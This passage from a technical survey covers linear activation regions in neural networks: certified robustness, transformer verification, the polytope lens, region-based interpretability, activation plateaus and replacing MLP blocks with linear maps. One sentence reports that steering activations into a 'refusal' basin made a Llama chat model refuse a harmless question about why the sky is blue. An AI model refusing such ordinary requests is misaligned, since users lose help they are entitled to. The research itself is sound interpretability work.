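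*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods that control steepness the undisputed state of the art on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Randomized smoothing instead classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, but it doesn't need to know the network's regions because it treats the network as a black box. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy with this approach on CIFAR-10 at a straight-line distance of 0.75, and 32.7% on ImageNet at a distance of 1.5.

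The networks are often still small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer convolutional network and says this matches recent work. Without certification, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, which Brau and colleagues report for a network trained partly on 300 million generated images.

Exact region-by-region calculations remain useful in control engineering, where a system's state may have only a few dimensions. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) trains a ReLU network as a Lyapunov function, a function that proves a system settles down because its value decreases as the system moves. The network's gradient is constant within each region, so the remaining nonlinearity comes only from the system. The paper's program lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools and proves the stability of some systems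 that leading verifiers could not handle.

### Attacks on transformers

An attacker who can only type text has to replace or add whole tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) instead checks whether the output stays the same for all vectors within a distance ε of a sentence's word vectors. This covers synonyms whose vectors are close enough, but also vast numbers of vectors that match no word.

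The distance to the nearest boundary is even less informative in a large model. Fahradyan and colleagues found that about 2,500 neurons in Pythia 160M switched within a very small neighborhood of an input. Replacing a token moves its vector much farther than that and can also change the vectors at later positions. A later section gives counts of neurons that change sign between prompts. If a harmless rewording crosses thousands of boundaries, we can't use a boundary crossing to identify an attack.

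Standard attention has no linear regions, which the argument requires, and its slope has no fixed limit. Suppose two tokens carry the single numbers 0 and M, and a head uses these numbers directly as queries, keys and values. At the first position, both scores are 0, so the output is M/2. Raising the first number by a small amount δ raises the output by about δM²/4, so the slope is about 25 for M = 10 and about 2,500 for M = 100. Normalization limits the length of the vectors, but LayerNorm can be arbitrarily steep when a vector's entries are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with robustness certificates at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

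The closest equivalent of a region certificate uses the attention pattern. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) first checks that each query keeps the same highest-scoring key for every allowed change, so that no query leaves its cell in the hard-attention picture. Softmax attention still varies inside a cell, so a second step bounds how far its output can move. As with ReLU networks, a fixed pattern does not guarantee the class by itself, but the predicted class cannot change if the margin is large enough compared with this movement and the slope of the later layers.

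Ataei attributes the main difficulty to the product of queries and keys, not to softmax. If both vary, finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, or the attacker must choose from a list of replacement tokens, an algorithm can find the worst case exactly. Ataei's certificates for the heads of GPT-2 small were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from standard linear bounds, but each covers a single head, not the whole model.

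Tests on complete transformers use much smaller models. The vision transformers in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe have two or three layers with three heads each, and use batch normalization instead of LayerNorm. They classify about 60% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the task is to prove that their predictions stay the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) tests its certificates on MNIST models that divide each image into 16 or 49 tokens.

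Apart from the local complexity experiments in the previous section, no study appears to have compared region structure with the success of attacks on a vision or language transformer. The closest is *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), which tracked the neurons most affected by attacks on a vision transformer. The attacks affected few neurons in the first three layers, 30–40% in the middle layers by one of its measures, and fewer again in the last one or two layers. The paper did not examine whether the attacks switched these neurons on or off, or how close the neurons were to switching beforehand.

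A direct test would check whether, for each image, the distance to the nearest sign change predicts the size of the smallest successful attack better than the margin divided by the slope does.

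## Groups of regions as units of interpretation

In September 2022, Black and colleagues proposed on an online forum that groups of neighboring activation regions can serve as interpretable units, each with one meaning. They called this approach the polytope lens.

### Neurons and directions with several meanings

The neuron is the simplest candidate for a unit of interpretation, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Black and colleagues show a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

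Another candidate unit is a direction, a weighted combination of neurons. In this view, a network represents each feature of its input as a vector and adds up the vectors of all the features present. A vector's direction identifies the feature, and its length gives the feature's strength. If there are no more features than neurons, the vectors can all be at right angles. If there are more, the vectors have to overlap, which researchers call superposition, and a neuron that detects one feature also responds weakly to others.

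Suppose a network stores five features as vectors of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. A neuron that projects its input onto the first vector gets 1 when only that feature is present, and 0.31 when only a neighboring feature is. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying ReLU removes this interference, since the neuron outputs 0.69 for its own feature and 0 for a neighbor. The interference returns if both neighbors are present at once, or if a single neighbor is twice as strong as usual, because the output is then 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31.

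When Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar in InceptionV1, an image classifier, the network began to classify the picture as a cheetah. In a purely linear network, this scaling would not change the prediction. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within some range of activation strengths, and the directions view does not define where that range ends.

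### Nearby regions with similar maps

Within one activation region, the later layers apply a single affine map, so a direction has a consistent effect there. Crossing one boundary switches only one neuron on or off. Black and colleagues infer that neighboring regions usually apply similar maps, and that the network treats two inputs more differently the more neurons differ between their activation patterns. They suggest that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps, so a network can give two inputs the same meaning by sending them to nearby regions.

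The inference holds only if no single neuron has unusually large weights. Counting the neurons that differ has the same weakness as counting regions, because a boundary where the function barely bends counts as much as one where it bends sharply.

Black and colleagues derived three predictions:

1. A direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions that each have one meaning.
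2. Region boundaries are denser between inputs with different meanings than between inputs with the same meaning.
3. When a hidden vector is scaled up or down, the network's prediction tends to change where the vector crosses many boundaries.

### Clustering activation patterns

To test the first prediction, Black and colleagues ran text from the Pile, a large public dataset, through GPT-2 small and recorded the activation patterns of its MLP blocks. They used a standard clustering algorithm to group tokens whose patterns differed in few neurons. Many of the resulting clusters had a recognizable theme. In early layers, one cluster contained "http" and "https". In later layers, there were clusters for decimal points in numbers, spans of time, and words describing groups of patients in medical trials.

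This fits the prediction, but two simpler methods gave similar results. Black and colleagues clustered the activations directly, without converting them to on-off patterns, and report that most of these clusters had a single meaning in both GPT-2 small and InceptionV1. They also used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates every activation vector as a sum of a few shared directions with non-negative weights. They extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small and compared them with the clusters of patterns. The directions also had largely single meanings, so at least some directions keep their meaning across regions.

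Activation patterns may add little to the vectors themselves because they mostly record a vector's direction. If a block has random weights and no biases, the chance that a neuron is on for one vector and off for another is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. In such a block with 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small, two vectors 30 degrees apart would differ in about 512 neurons, give or take 21, enough to estimate the angle to within about one degree. Clustering the patterns of an untrained block would group vectors by direction, much as clustering the vectors does. Black and colleagues were mildly surprised that patterns worked so well without the sizes of the activations, and explained that each pattern confines the activations to a small area.

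These experiments therefore don't show that GPT-2's learned boundaries matter. A suitable control would compare the clusters with those from a block with random weights that receives the same vectors. The evidence is also mainly example clusters, so it is hard to say whether patterns work better or worse than plain activations.

### Boundary density and scaling

The test of the second prediction did include an untrained network. For pairs of images, Black and colleagues took the activation vectors at a hidden layer of InceptionV1 and counted the neurons from that layer to the output whose states differed between the two images. They divided this count by the distance between the two vectors because images of different classes are usually farther apart, and distance alone would put more boundaries between them.

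In the trained network, but not the untrained one, boundaries were less dense between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically significant (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and larger in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues expected early layers to separate classes less clearly, because images of two dogs can share fur and a tail but differ in most of their lines and curves.

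The result agrees with Humayun and colleagues' finding that region boundaries concentrate along a classifier's decision boundary. But a classifier's output has to change between classes, so measuring that change directly might show the same difference. The test also used whole image classes, and Black and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on GPT-2.

The third prediction held only in part. When Black and colleagues shrank a vector in InceptionV1 toward zero, it crossed a dense band of boundaries, roughly halfway to the origin for the images they plotted. The band appeared in every direction they tried, including random ones, but not in the untrained network. When they enlarged the vector, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed, often several times. They conclude that boundaries mark only the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its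 meaning.

The three-neuron example shows how this can happen. Suppose the sign of f decides the class. Doubling the input from (0.6, 0.6) to (1.2, 1.2) changes f from 1.2 to −0.6, so the class changes, but the input stays in the region where f = −2x − y + 3. Once an input has been scaled up far enough, further scaling crosses no more first-layer boundaries, but an affine function can still change a great deal.

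The untrained network is also a weak control. Black and colleagues noticed that its outputs for different inputs converged, and suspected that their version of InceptionV1, which uses batch normalization, was the cause. If the same thing happened in the density test, the comparison may be weaker evidence about the effect of training than it seems.

### Objections to the polytope lens

Readers of the forum post raised several objections, and Black and colleagues answered most of them. One objection was that normalization should lead training to favor meaningful directions. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer, which is harmless if features are directions. If features are regions, rescaling may move the vector into a different region, and the scaling factor depends on every other feature present. Black and colleagues found this reasonable and said they had not thought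 much about normalization. They added that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions, because if every boundary passes through the origin, the regions are cones, which amount to sets of directions.

The objection is stronger for a single MLP block, because normalization removes a vector's length, so scaling the residual stream cannot change the block's activation pattern. Scaling can still matter over several blocks because each block adds its output to the unnormalized stream. If the stream is (1, 0) and a block adds (0, 1), the sum points 45 degrees away from the first axis. Doubling the stream to (2, 0) leaves the block's output unchanged, but the sum then points about 27 degrees away, so the next block receives a different input. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, also from Conjecture, goes further and calls both directions and polytopes unhelpful for understanding what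 normalization does to a network's representations.

A second objection was that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so we can't learn how to interpret a trained network from the fact that it has them. The directions view also allows for nonlinearity. It assumes that there are meaningful directions before and after each nonlinear step, and researchers study how the step turns one set into the other.

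Another reader asked how regions could combine. In the directions view, a photo of a duck on a sunny day is roughly the vector for "duck" plus the vector for "sunny". A region containing such photos has no separate part for "sunny" that it shares with a region containing photos of cats on sunny days. Black and colleagues agreed that this was a major open question. They suggested looking for directions among the activation patterns instead of clustering the patterns, but expected that these directions would interact and could not always be added.

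Another suggestion was to measure how much a layer's output changes between two points instead of counting the boundaries between them, which also works for smooth activations. They answered that their approach extends to smooth activations too, if each neuron's on-off state becomes a probability. For GELU, that probability is exactly Φ(z). But the extension doesn't give a reason to prefer counting boundaries, and Gamba and colleagues' experiments on generalization favored measuring the change.

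The clusters grouped whole activation vectors, and it is not surprising that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Strong evidence for the polytope lens would be a single direction that splits into segments with different meanings. Clustering whole vectors does not test for this.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, later tested something close to it on Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2 and BERT. They recorded the values of individual coordinates of the models' hidden vectors for texts labeled by topic, sentiment or emotion. For the coordinates that responded most strongly to a label, the values for each label formed a bell curve, often with little overlap between labels. In news articles, for example, middle values of one Llama coordinate were associated with science and technology, while business articles appeared at higher values and world news and sports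 at lower ones. Erasing a label by changing only the values in its range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to the other labels than switching off the whole coordinate (14 for Llama).

These ranges split a direction into meaningful segments, but they come from the average and spread of the data, not from any neuron's boundary. The directions view can also explain them, because if each topic shifts a coordinate by a fixed amount and the rest of the text adds random variation, each topic's values form their own bell curve along that coordinate.

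Black and colleagues wrote that they were not sure the benefits of their approach outweighed its drawbacks. It replaces directions that are valid everywhere with directions that are valid only locally, and it had not given them features that could be understood independently of one another. If networks represent most things linearly, it would add little. By 2025 Lee Sharkey, one of the two lead authors, was working on a different approach. In the AXRP interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), he describes the aim as breaking up a network's parameters instead of its activations.

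### Mixtures of factor analyzers

The idea of dividing activation space into meaningful regions returned in 2026 without the on-off patterns. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a statistical model from the 1990s called a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). It assumes that the activations of a layer form many overlapping clouds, and describes each one by a center μ and a small set of directions W in which it is stretched. An activation x in a given cloud is then approximately

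x ≈ μ + Wz

where z is a short list of coordinates within the cloud. Training adjusts the centers and directions to make the observed activations as probable as possible, and each activation belongs mainly to the cloud that explains it best.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two depths in each model and with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. They trained each MFA on 100 million activations and gave each region ten directions, although the activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions.

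An MFA's regions are not linear regions of the language model. The MFA does not use the weights of the layers that process the activations, the researchers choose the number of regions in advance, and the boundaries between regions are generally curved. "Linear" here means that the data in each region lies close to a flat ten-dimensional surface, and the model may apply many different maps within a single region.

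Some regions covered a broad theme, while others covered a single word in different contexts. One region covered movie genres. Its center made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, and its directions separated fantasy from television and from spy stories. A narrower region covered the word "National", with directions for sports leagues and for government committees. Related regions tended to be close together. Of 670 regions, 61% had at least one region with the same theme among their three nearest neighbors, although it is hard to judge whether that is high without the figure for randomly chosen regions.

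The main comparison is with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the most common tool for finding directions with single meanings. An SAE learns a long list of directions and expresses each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder is a layer of ReLU or similar units, so it has linear regions, one for each set of features that can be active together. *SplInterp* (2025) shows that for a given division into regions, the most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder uses a center and a few local directions in each region, which is close to what an MFA does. An SAE gives up some of this accuracy to express every activation as a sum of features with single meanings.

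An SAE can also have far more regions than an MFA. An SAE with 10,000 features, 50 of them active at a time, has up to 3 × 10¹³⁵ regions, while the largest MFAs have 32,000. If the number of regions determined how useful a description is, SAEs should be much more useful than MFAs.

Shafran and colleagues found the opposite in most of their tests. They broke down 50 activations with each method and measured what share of the parts' total length came from those that matched the context. The average was 96% for MFAs and 29% for SAEs. The two figures are not fully comparable, partly because an MFA breaks an activation into only two parts, the center of its region and its position within that region. The judging also differed. Human annotators judged the position by comparing nearby examples with distant ones, while a language model judged whether each SAE feature's existing description fitted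 the text. Black and colleagues had also pointed out that clustering allows only one feature to be active at a time, so a region with a clear theme can still combine several features that an SAE would separate.

A stricter test is to intervene by replacing the part of an activation that is supposed to hold a piece of information, such as a city's continent, and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The table gives accuracies for Gemma-2-2B on three facts about cities and on a multiple-choice task, where the information is the position of the correct answer. DAS is a leading supervised method.

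| Information | SAE | MFA | MFA, centers only | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 86% | 84.2% |
| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 64% | 69.7% |
| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 59% | 67.7% |
| Answer position | 64.9% | 80.2% | 39% | 92.0% |

The MFA beat the SAE on all four tasks both here and in Llama-3.1-8B, though in Llama global directions from principal component analysis did better than the MFA on answer position. The centers alone were enough for the facts about cities, so the model stores these facts largely in where the activation lies. Answer position depended on the directions inside each region.

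Shafran and colleagues also steered the models by moving an activation part of the way toward a region's center, then rated the resulting text. Compared with adding an SAE direction, this roughly doubled the median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, although it did worse at the earlier of the two Llama layers. Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently improve the results. Telling the model in the prompt what to write about worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

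An independent benchmark, *MAxBench*, points to the same explanation. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods, including MFAs and SAEs, on four models and six concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They drew random points from each method's representation of a concept, moved the model's activations toward them, and checked whether the generated text mentioned the concept and covered its different members. Affine subspaces, flat surfaces that need not pass through the origin, worked more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin.

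Most of this advantage came from the offset, the point on which the surface is centered, rather than from the choice of directions. For most of the affine methods, the offset was the average activation for the concept, which can be computed without knowing the model's region boundaries. No method consistently beat prompting in this benchmark either.

### Laguerre cells as concepts

Ma and Wolfinger object that the regions of an MFA are clusters found in data, without an exact definition. They take their regions from the model's weights instead. After the last layer, a transformer scores each token in its vocabulary by the dot product of the final vector with that token's output vector, plus a bias in some models. Grouping final vectors by their highest-scoring token, which is the top prediction, divides the space into the cells of a power diagram, as the keys of a hard-attention head do.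 Ma and Wolfinger call these Laguerre cells.

In this account, a concept is one cell and a category is a union of cells. The concept "dog" is the set of final vectors for which the model's top prediction is "dog", and "pet" combines the cells for tokens such as "dog", "cat" and "bird". The definition is exact, but it ties every concept to a single token, so an idea that takes several words has no cell of its own. There is at most one cell per token, so models with the same vocabulary have the same maximum number of cells.

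To test the definition, Ma and Wolfinger trained linear classifiers to separate two categories, such as animals and plants, using different representations of each concept. In Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, the cells gave an error of 11.1% for animals and plants, compared with 12.1% and 14.5% for two earlier definitions based on vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, the better of the earlier definitions had an error of 8.7%, compared with 10.8% for the cells. For events and mental concepts, the cells had the lowest error in both models.

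These differences are small and may not come from the cells. Ma and Wolfinger represent a cell by its center (half the token's output vector) and a number that, by their formulas, is the token's bias with its sign reversed. Many models have no bias in the last layer. In those models this number is always zero, so the test compares output vectors with other vectors and does not use the shapes of the cells.

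They also use the cells to find hierarchies, such as dogs being a kind of animal. They score how strongly one token "dominates" another, using the centers and weights of the two cells, and interpret a positive score as one cell containing the other. But cells in the same diagram don't overlap, so neither can contain the other. With output vectors (3, 0) and (1, 0) and no biases, the first token has a score of 1 over the second, but the second still has a cell, where x is negative. A positive score means that the second token's center lies on the first token's side of the boundary between them.

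It can still be informative as a measure of similarity and length. Ma and Wolfinger compared each score with the average score for random tokens, and identified members of four categories more accurately than an earlier method in seven of eight comparisons. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 88% in Phi-2, where random guessing would give about 50%, and from 45% to 92% in Pythia-70M.

For vectors in the middle layers, they introduce a method called Geometric Lens. It runs a token's vector from some layer through the rest of the model, letting the token attend only to itself, and labels the vector's region with the final prediction. In a single-token transformer with piecewise linear MLP blocks, each such vector does lie in a linear region, as an earlier section explained. But the lens never computes that region's boundaries or affine map, doesn't use the number of regions, and works the same way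 in a model with smooth activations.

Calling the prediction the region's label also assumes that every point in the region gets the same prediction. Zhang and Wu found small networks in which this is far from true.

Ma and Wolfinger tested the lens on prompts designed to mislead, such as one that describes a world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names and then asks which city the Louvre is in. The models usually named one of the two irrelevant cities, and their ordinary answers were correct at most 19% of the time. Applying Geometric Lens to the vector at layer 20 recovered the correct city in 6% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the city. The lens was the best or tied for the best in all twelve combinations of four models and three cities.

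The other methods were Logit Lens, which applies the last layer directly to the vector, and Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a different prompt. Ma and Wolfinger chose layer 20 because Geometric Lens had given factually correct tokens around there in an earlier example, so the choice may have favored Geometric Lens. They leave steering a model with the cells or the lens to future work, and they have not compared either with sparse autoencoders.

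## Changing or removing nonlinearity in trained language models

The most successful methods in the previous section did not use a model's region boundaries. A more direct test of whether boundaries matter is to push activations across many of them, or remove a block's nonlinearity entirely, and measure how much the output changes.

### Moving from one prompt to another

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak and colleagues took two prompts and moved a model's internal state gradually from one to the other:

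1. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream vector at the last token, after the first layer. Call the two vectors A and B.
2. Run the model on the first prompt again, but replace A with the mixture A + α(B − A). Do this for 50 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1.
3. For each α, measure how far the vector after the last layer has moved from its value in the unmodified run.
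4. Divide by the distance at α = 1, so that every curve runs from 0 to 1.

If the output changes at a steady rate, the curve is a straight line. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "very" replaced by "in". In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the output barely changed near either end of the path between them and jumped in the middle. The gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens, "quiet" and "a", followed a similar curve. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions, and other researchers call them activation plateaus.

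They repeated the procedure with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was flat, then steep, then flat again, and the jump was sharper in larger models. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, and the jump sharpened during training. The sharpening leveled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion-parameter one. The pattern also appeared in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

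Janiak and colleagues then compared the jumps with neuron boundaries. Each MLP block of Qwen2-0.5B has 4,864 gates, which act as on-off neurons. Between the two ends of a typical path, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last block changed sign, while the output jumped about once. Janiak and colleagues call this gate count a weak lower bound on the number of boundaries crossed, since it leaves out the other 23 blocks and any gate that switched and switched back. The gates belong to SwiGLU units, which are not piecewise linear, so they mark on-off cells rather than linear regions.

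We would expect about this many sign changes from the size of the block. In a random block without biases, two vectors 45 degrees apart would already differ in about 1,216 of 4,864 gates. The useful result is that there is only a single jump despite so many sign changes, which means that most crossings have little effect on their own, though they could still matter together. In GPT-2 Large, sign changes are moderately denser at the jump than elsewhere on the path, so a jump may occur where many neurons switch at nearly the same point.

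Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions correspond to differences in meaning. For three pairs they wrote to be similar, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curves were nearly straight, which they interpret as both vectors lying in the same region. They also sorted the randomly chosen pairs by the curve's maximum slope, which is 1 for a straight line. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs above 10 ended in different ones.

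That result complicates their interpretation. One of the smooth pairs matches a passage about striking up a tune with one about selling furniture, which have little in common except that both end in "the". After a single layer, the vector at the last position probably still reflects mostly the last token. The rest of the first prompt also stays in place, so the earlier words of the second prompt can have an effect only through that vector. The experiment therefore comes close to swapping one word for another, and the regions may depend more on the last token than on the meaning of the text. The three handwritten pairs do end in different words, which is some evidence that meaning matters, but the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

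A straight curve is also ambiguous. Janiak and colleagues take it to mean that both vectors share a region if the model is trained, and that there are no stable regions if it is untrained. The curve doesn't show how much the output changed, because step 4 divides by the total change.

### Where the plateaus come from

The plateaus come mainly from the MLP blocks. If we hold the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large fixed along the path, the plateaus disappear, while fixing the attention outputs makes little difference. The plateaus also build up gradually, becoming sharper with more layers between the change and the measurement. This fits Janiak and colleagues' finding that the jump was smoother but still present when they changed the vector after layer 7 instead of layer 1.

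One explanation is that plateaus absorb the small errors that arise when superposition makes features interfere with one another. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether models respond more to directions that represent features than to arbitrary mixtures of them, as a model should if it corrects errors.

They rotated vectors in layer 2 toward a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the output near the end of the model had changed by more than a set threshold. Some directions were likely features, such as the average difference between prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then repeated the test with mixtures of two directions and summarized the results with an exponent p. If p is 2, rotating toward a mixture crosses the threshold as easily as rotating toward either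 direction alone, once each direction is rescaled by its own recorded angle. If p is larger, the vector has to rotate farther toward the mixture.

The median p was 2.30 for the likely features and about 2 for random directions, and p stayed above 2 for the likely features in all six models tested. One of these was Gemma-2-9B, so at least one Gemma model does have plateaus. The effect is small, since with p = 2.3 an equal mixture has to go only about 5% farther than a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their directions only approximate the true features, which pulls p toward 2. In a toy network whose features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4, so an equal mixture had to go about 12% to 15% farther.

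They suggest that plateaus could instead be a form of learned robustness unrelated to error correction, or that the layers could be pulling activations back toward a lower-dimensional surface where those from normal text lie.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved an activation vector around a circle centered on the origin in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and measured how fast the output of a later layer changed. It changed slowly near activations from real text and fastest about 90 degrees away from them.

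On a circle through two activations from real text, a ridge of high speed lay between them. Synthetic vectors with the same average and covariance as real activations also lay in a low-speed area, but two of them generally shared the same area, with no ridge between them. The height of the ridge distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ridges therefore depend on where real activations lie, whereas a neuron's boundary cuts through the whole space whether or not any text comes near it.

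Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether these low-speed areas, which they call basins, affect behavior. Adding a fixed vector to Llama's activations for English text often makes the model continue in Chinese. They predicted that this works best when the addition moves the activation to the bottom of a neighboring basin, and compared ways of choosing its strength on 10,000 tokens of web text:

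| How the strength is chosen | Next token is Chinese | Next token is not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between the two languages' averages | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One strength, tuned on other text | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Bottom of the neighboring basin, for each token | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible strength for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. Aiming for the basin helped, though tuning a single strength had already given most of the improvement. In a separate test, moving one token's activation into a "refusal" basin made a Llama chat model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

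This is causal evidence that some large regions of activation space matter. But Finlayson and colleagues find the basins by measuring slope, without using any neuron's on-off boundary.

### Replacing an MLP block with a linear map

If a model uses the many regions of an MLP block, replacing the block with a single affine map should make its predictions much worse. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) recorded each block's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and computed the affine map that best predicts the outputs from the inputs. Balogh then replaced one block at a time with its map and measured perplexity on other text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

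| Model | Layers tested | Smallest increase in perplexity | Largest increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | All 36 | 0.4% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% (layer 5) | 117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% (layer 12) | 28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% (layer 6) | 31.7% (layer 2) |
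| Pythia-2.8B | All 32 | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513.2% (layer 0) |

The figures for GPT-2 Medium leave out layer 0 (the first layer), where Balogh calls the damage catastrophic. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing layer 0 raises perplexity from about 18 to about 109, which makes the model useless. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers that can be replaced with a perplexity increase of less than 4%, but the smallest increases among the layers tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B are about twice that.

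A ReLU block of the size used in GPT-2 Medium, with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 neurons in general position, has more than 10⁹⁹⁸ linear regions. Replacing the layer 8 block with an affine map, which has one region, raises GPT-2 Medium's perplexity by only 1.6%.

One reason may be that the inputs cover only a small part of the space, where most neurons are far from their boundaries. Balogh suggests two other reasons. The small bends of thousands of neurons may average out. The block also adds its output to a much larger residual stream, so even a strongly nonlinear block may change the total only slightly.

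### When the nonlinearity matters

Balogh also trained a gate for each layer, a simple classifier that decides at each token position whether to use the linear map or the full block. In GPT-2 Medium the gates sent 25% to 56% of positions to the linear map and raised perplexity by less than 1%. But in a layer where using the linear map everywhere raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, using it at a random 40% of positions should raise it by only about 0.6% to 1%. Some gates did better than that, and at 4 of the 23 layers perplexity fell slightly, by up to 0.10%.

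The gates predicted individual cases poorly, scoring 0.54 to 0.61 where 0.5 is chance. They could still work because the need for nonlinearity is very uneven across tokens. At layer 12, the linear map raised the loss by only 0.003 on the median token, but by 0.45 or more on one token in twenty.

Balogh looked for a simple rule to identify the difficult cases but found none. Of 221 words that seemed to need the full block at layer 12, 149 reappeared in other Wikipedia articles, and only 47 of those still seemed to need it. The correlation between a word's scores in the two samples was 0.04. Whether a word needs the full block therefore depends more on its context than on the word itself.

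Next, Balogh sorted the vectors entering the MLP blocks at layers 1, 12 and 23 into 20 clusters each. No cluster consisted mainly of cases where the linear map was good enough, or mainly of cases where it wasn't. If the model acted linearly in some large areas of activation space and not in others, this test should have had a chance of finding them. It can't rule out finer structure, because 20 clusters is very few and Balogh first reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions, which kept only 37% to 61% of their variation. The score for each token also depends on which word came next, so it is a noisy measure of what the block was doing. Black and colleagues found themes in clusters of GPT-2 activations, but activations that share a topic can still differ in whether they need the nonlinearity.

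### An independent check

In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) ran a similar test on every block of three 12-layer models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a Llama-style model with 160 million parameters and SwiGLU blocks. Whipp also measured the share of the variation in each block's output that the linear map explained on new tokens.

The fit varied widely between neighboring layers. In GPT-2 small, the linear map explained 99.6% of the variation at layer 2 but 22% at layer 8. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function, yet the map at layer 1 explained 95% in GPT-2 and 45% in Pythia. Each model's profile across layers hardly changed when Whipp replaced the Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles. The architecture therefore doesn't determine how linear a block is, which depends on what the model learned.

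A map that fit well could still make the model much worse. In the Llama-style model, the map explained 96% of the variation at layer 0, but using it raised perplexity by 76 points from its normal value of about 41. The share of variation explained can mislead because a few output coordinates vary far more than the rest. At layer 2 of GPT-2 small, the map explained 99.6% of the variation overall but only 16% for the median coordinate.

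A model can also keep working when the linear map fits poorly. Whipp tested two blocks of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, and the linear maps explained only 4% to 7% of the variation. Perplexity rose from 19.8 by 2.9 to 5.1 points, or 15% to 26%. A map that explains so little is barely better than a constant, so the model was probably working with almost none of the block's usual output. In any of the replacement results, a small loss in performance can therefore mean that the block is nearly linear or that the model doesn't need it much. Replacing the block with its average output would separate the two explanations.

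Whipp's and Balogh's results agree well on layer 2 of Pythia-160M, where both found an increase of over 50 points. They disagree on layer 0, where Balogh's figure works out to about 8 points and Whipp's is 52. The studies used different amounts of text and slightly different fitting methods, so the increase from replacing a single block may be sensitive to such details.

### Replacing several blocks

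The effect of replacing one block is a poor guide to the effect of replacing many. Balogh found that replacing a single middle layer of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5% in most cases. If these increases compounded, replacing layers 4 to 15 together would raise perplexity by at most about 35%, but the actual increase was 246%. Part of the reason may be that each map was fitted to the activations of the intact model, and its inputs change once earlier blocks are replaced. The remaining blocks may also be able to compensate for one replaced block but not for twelve.

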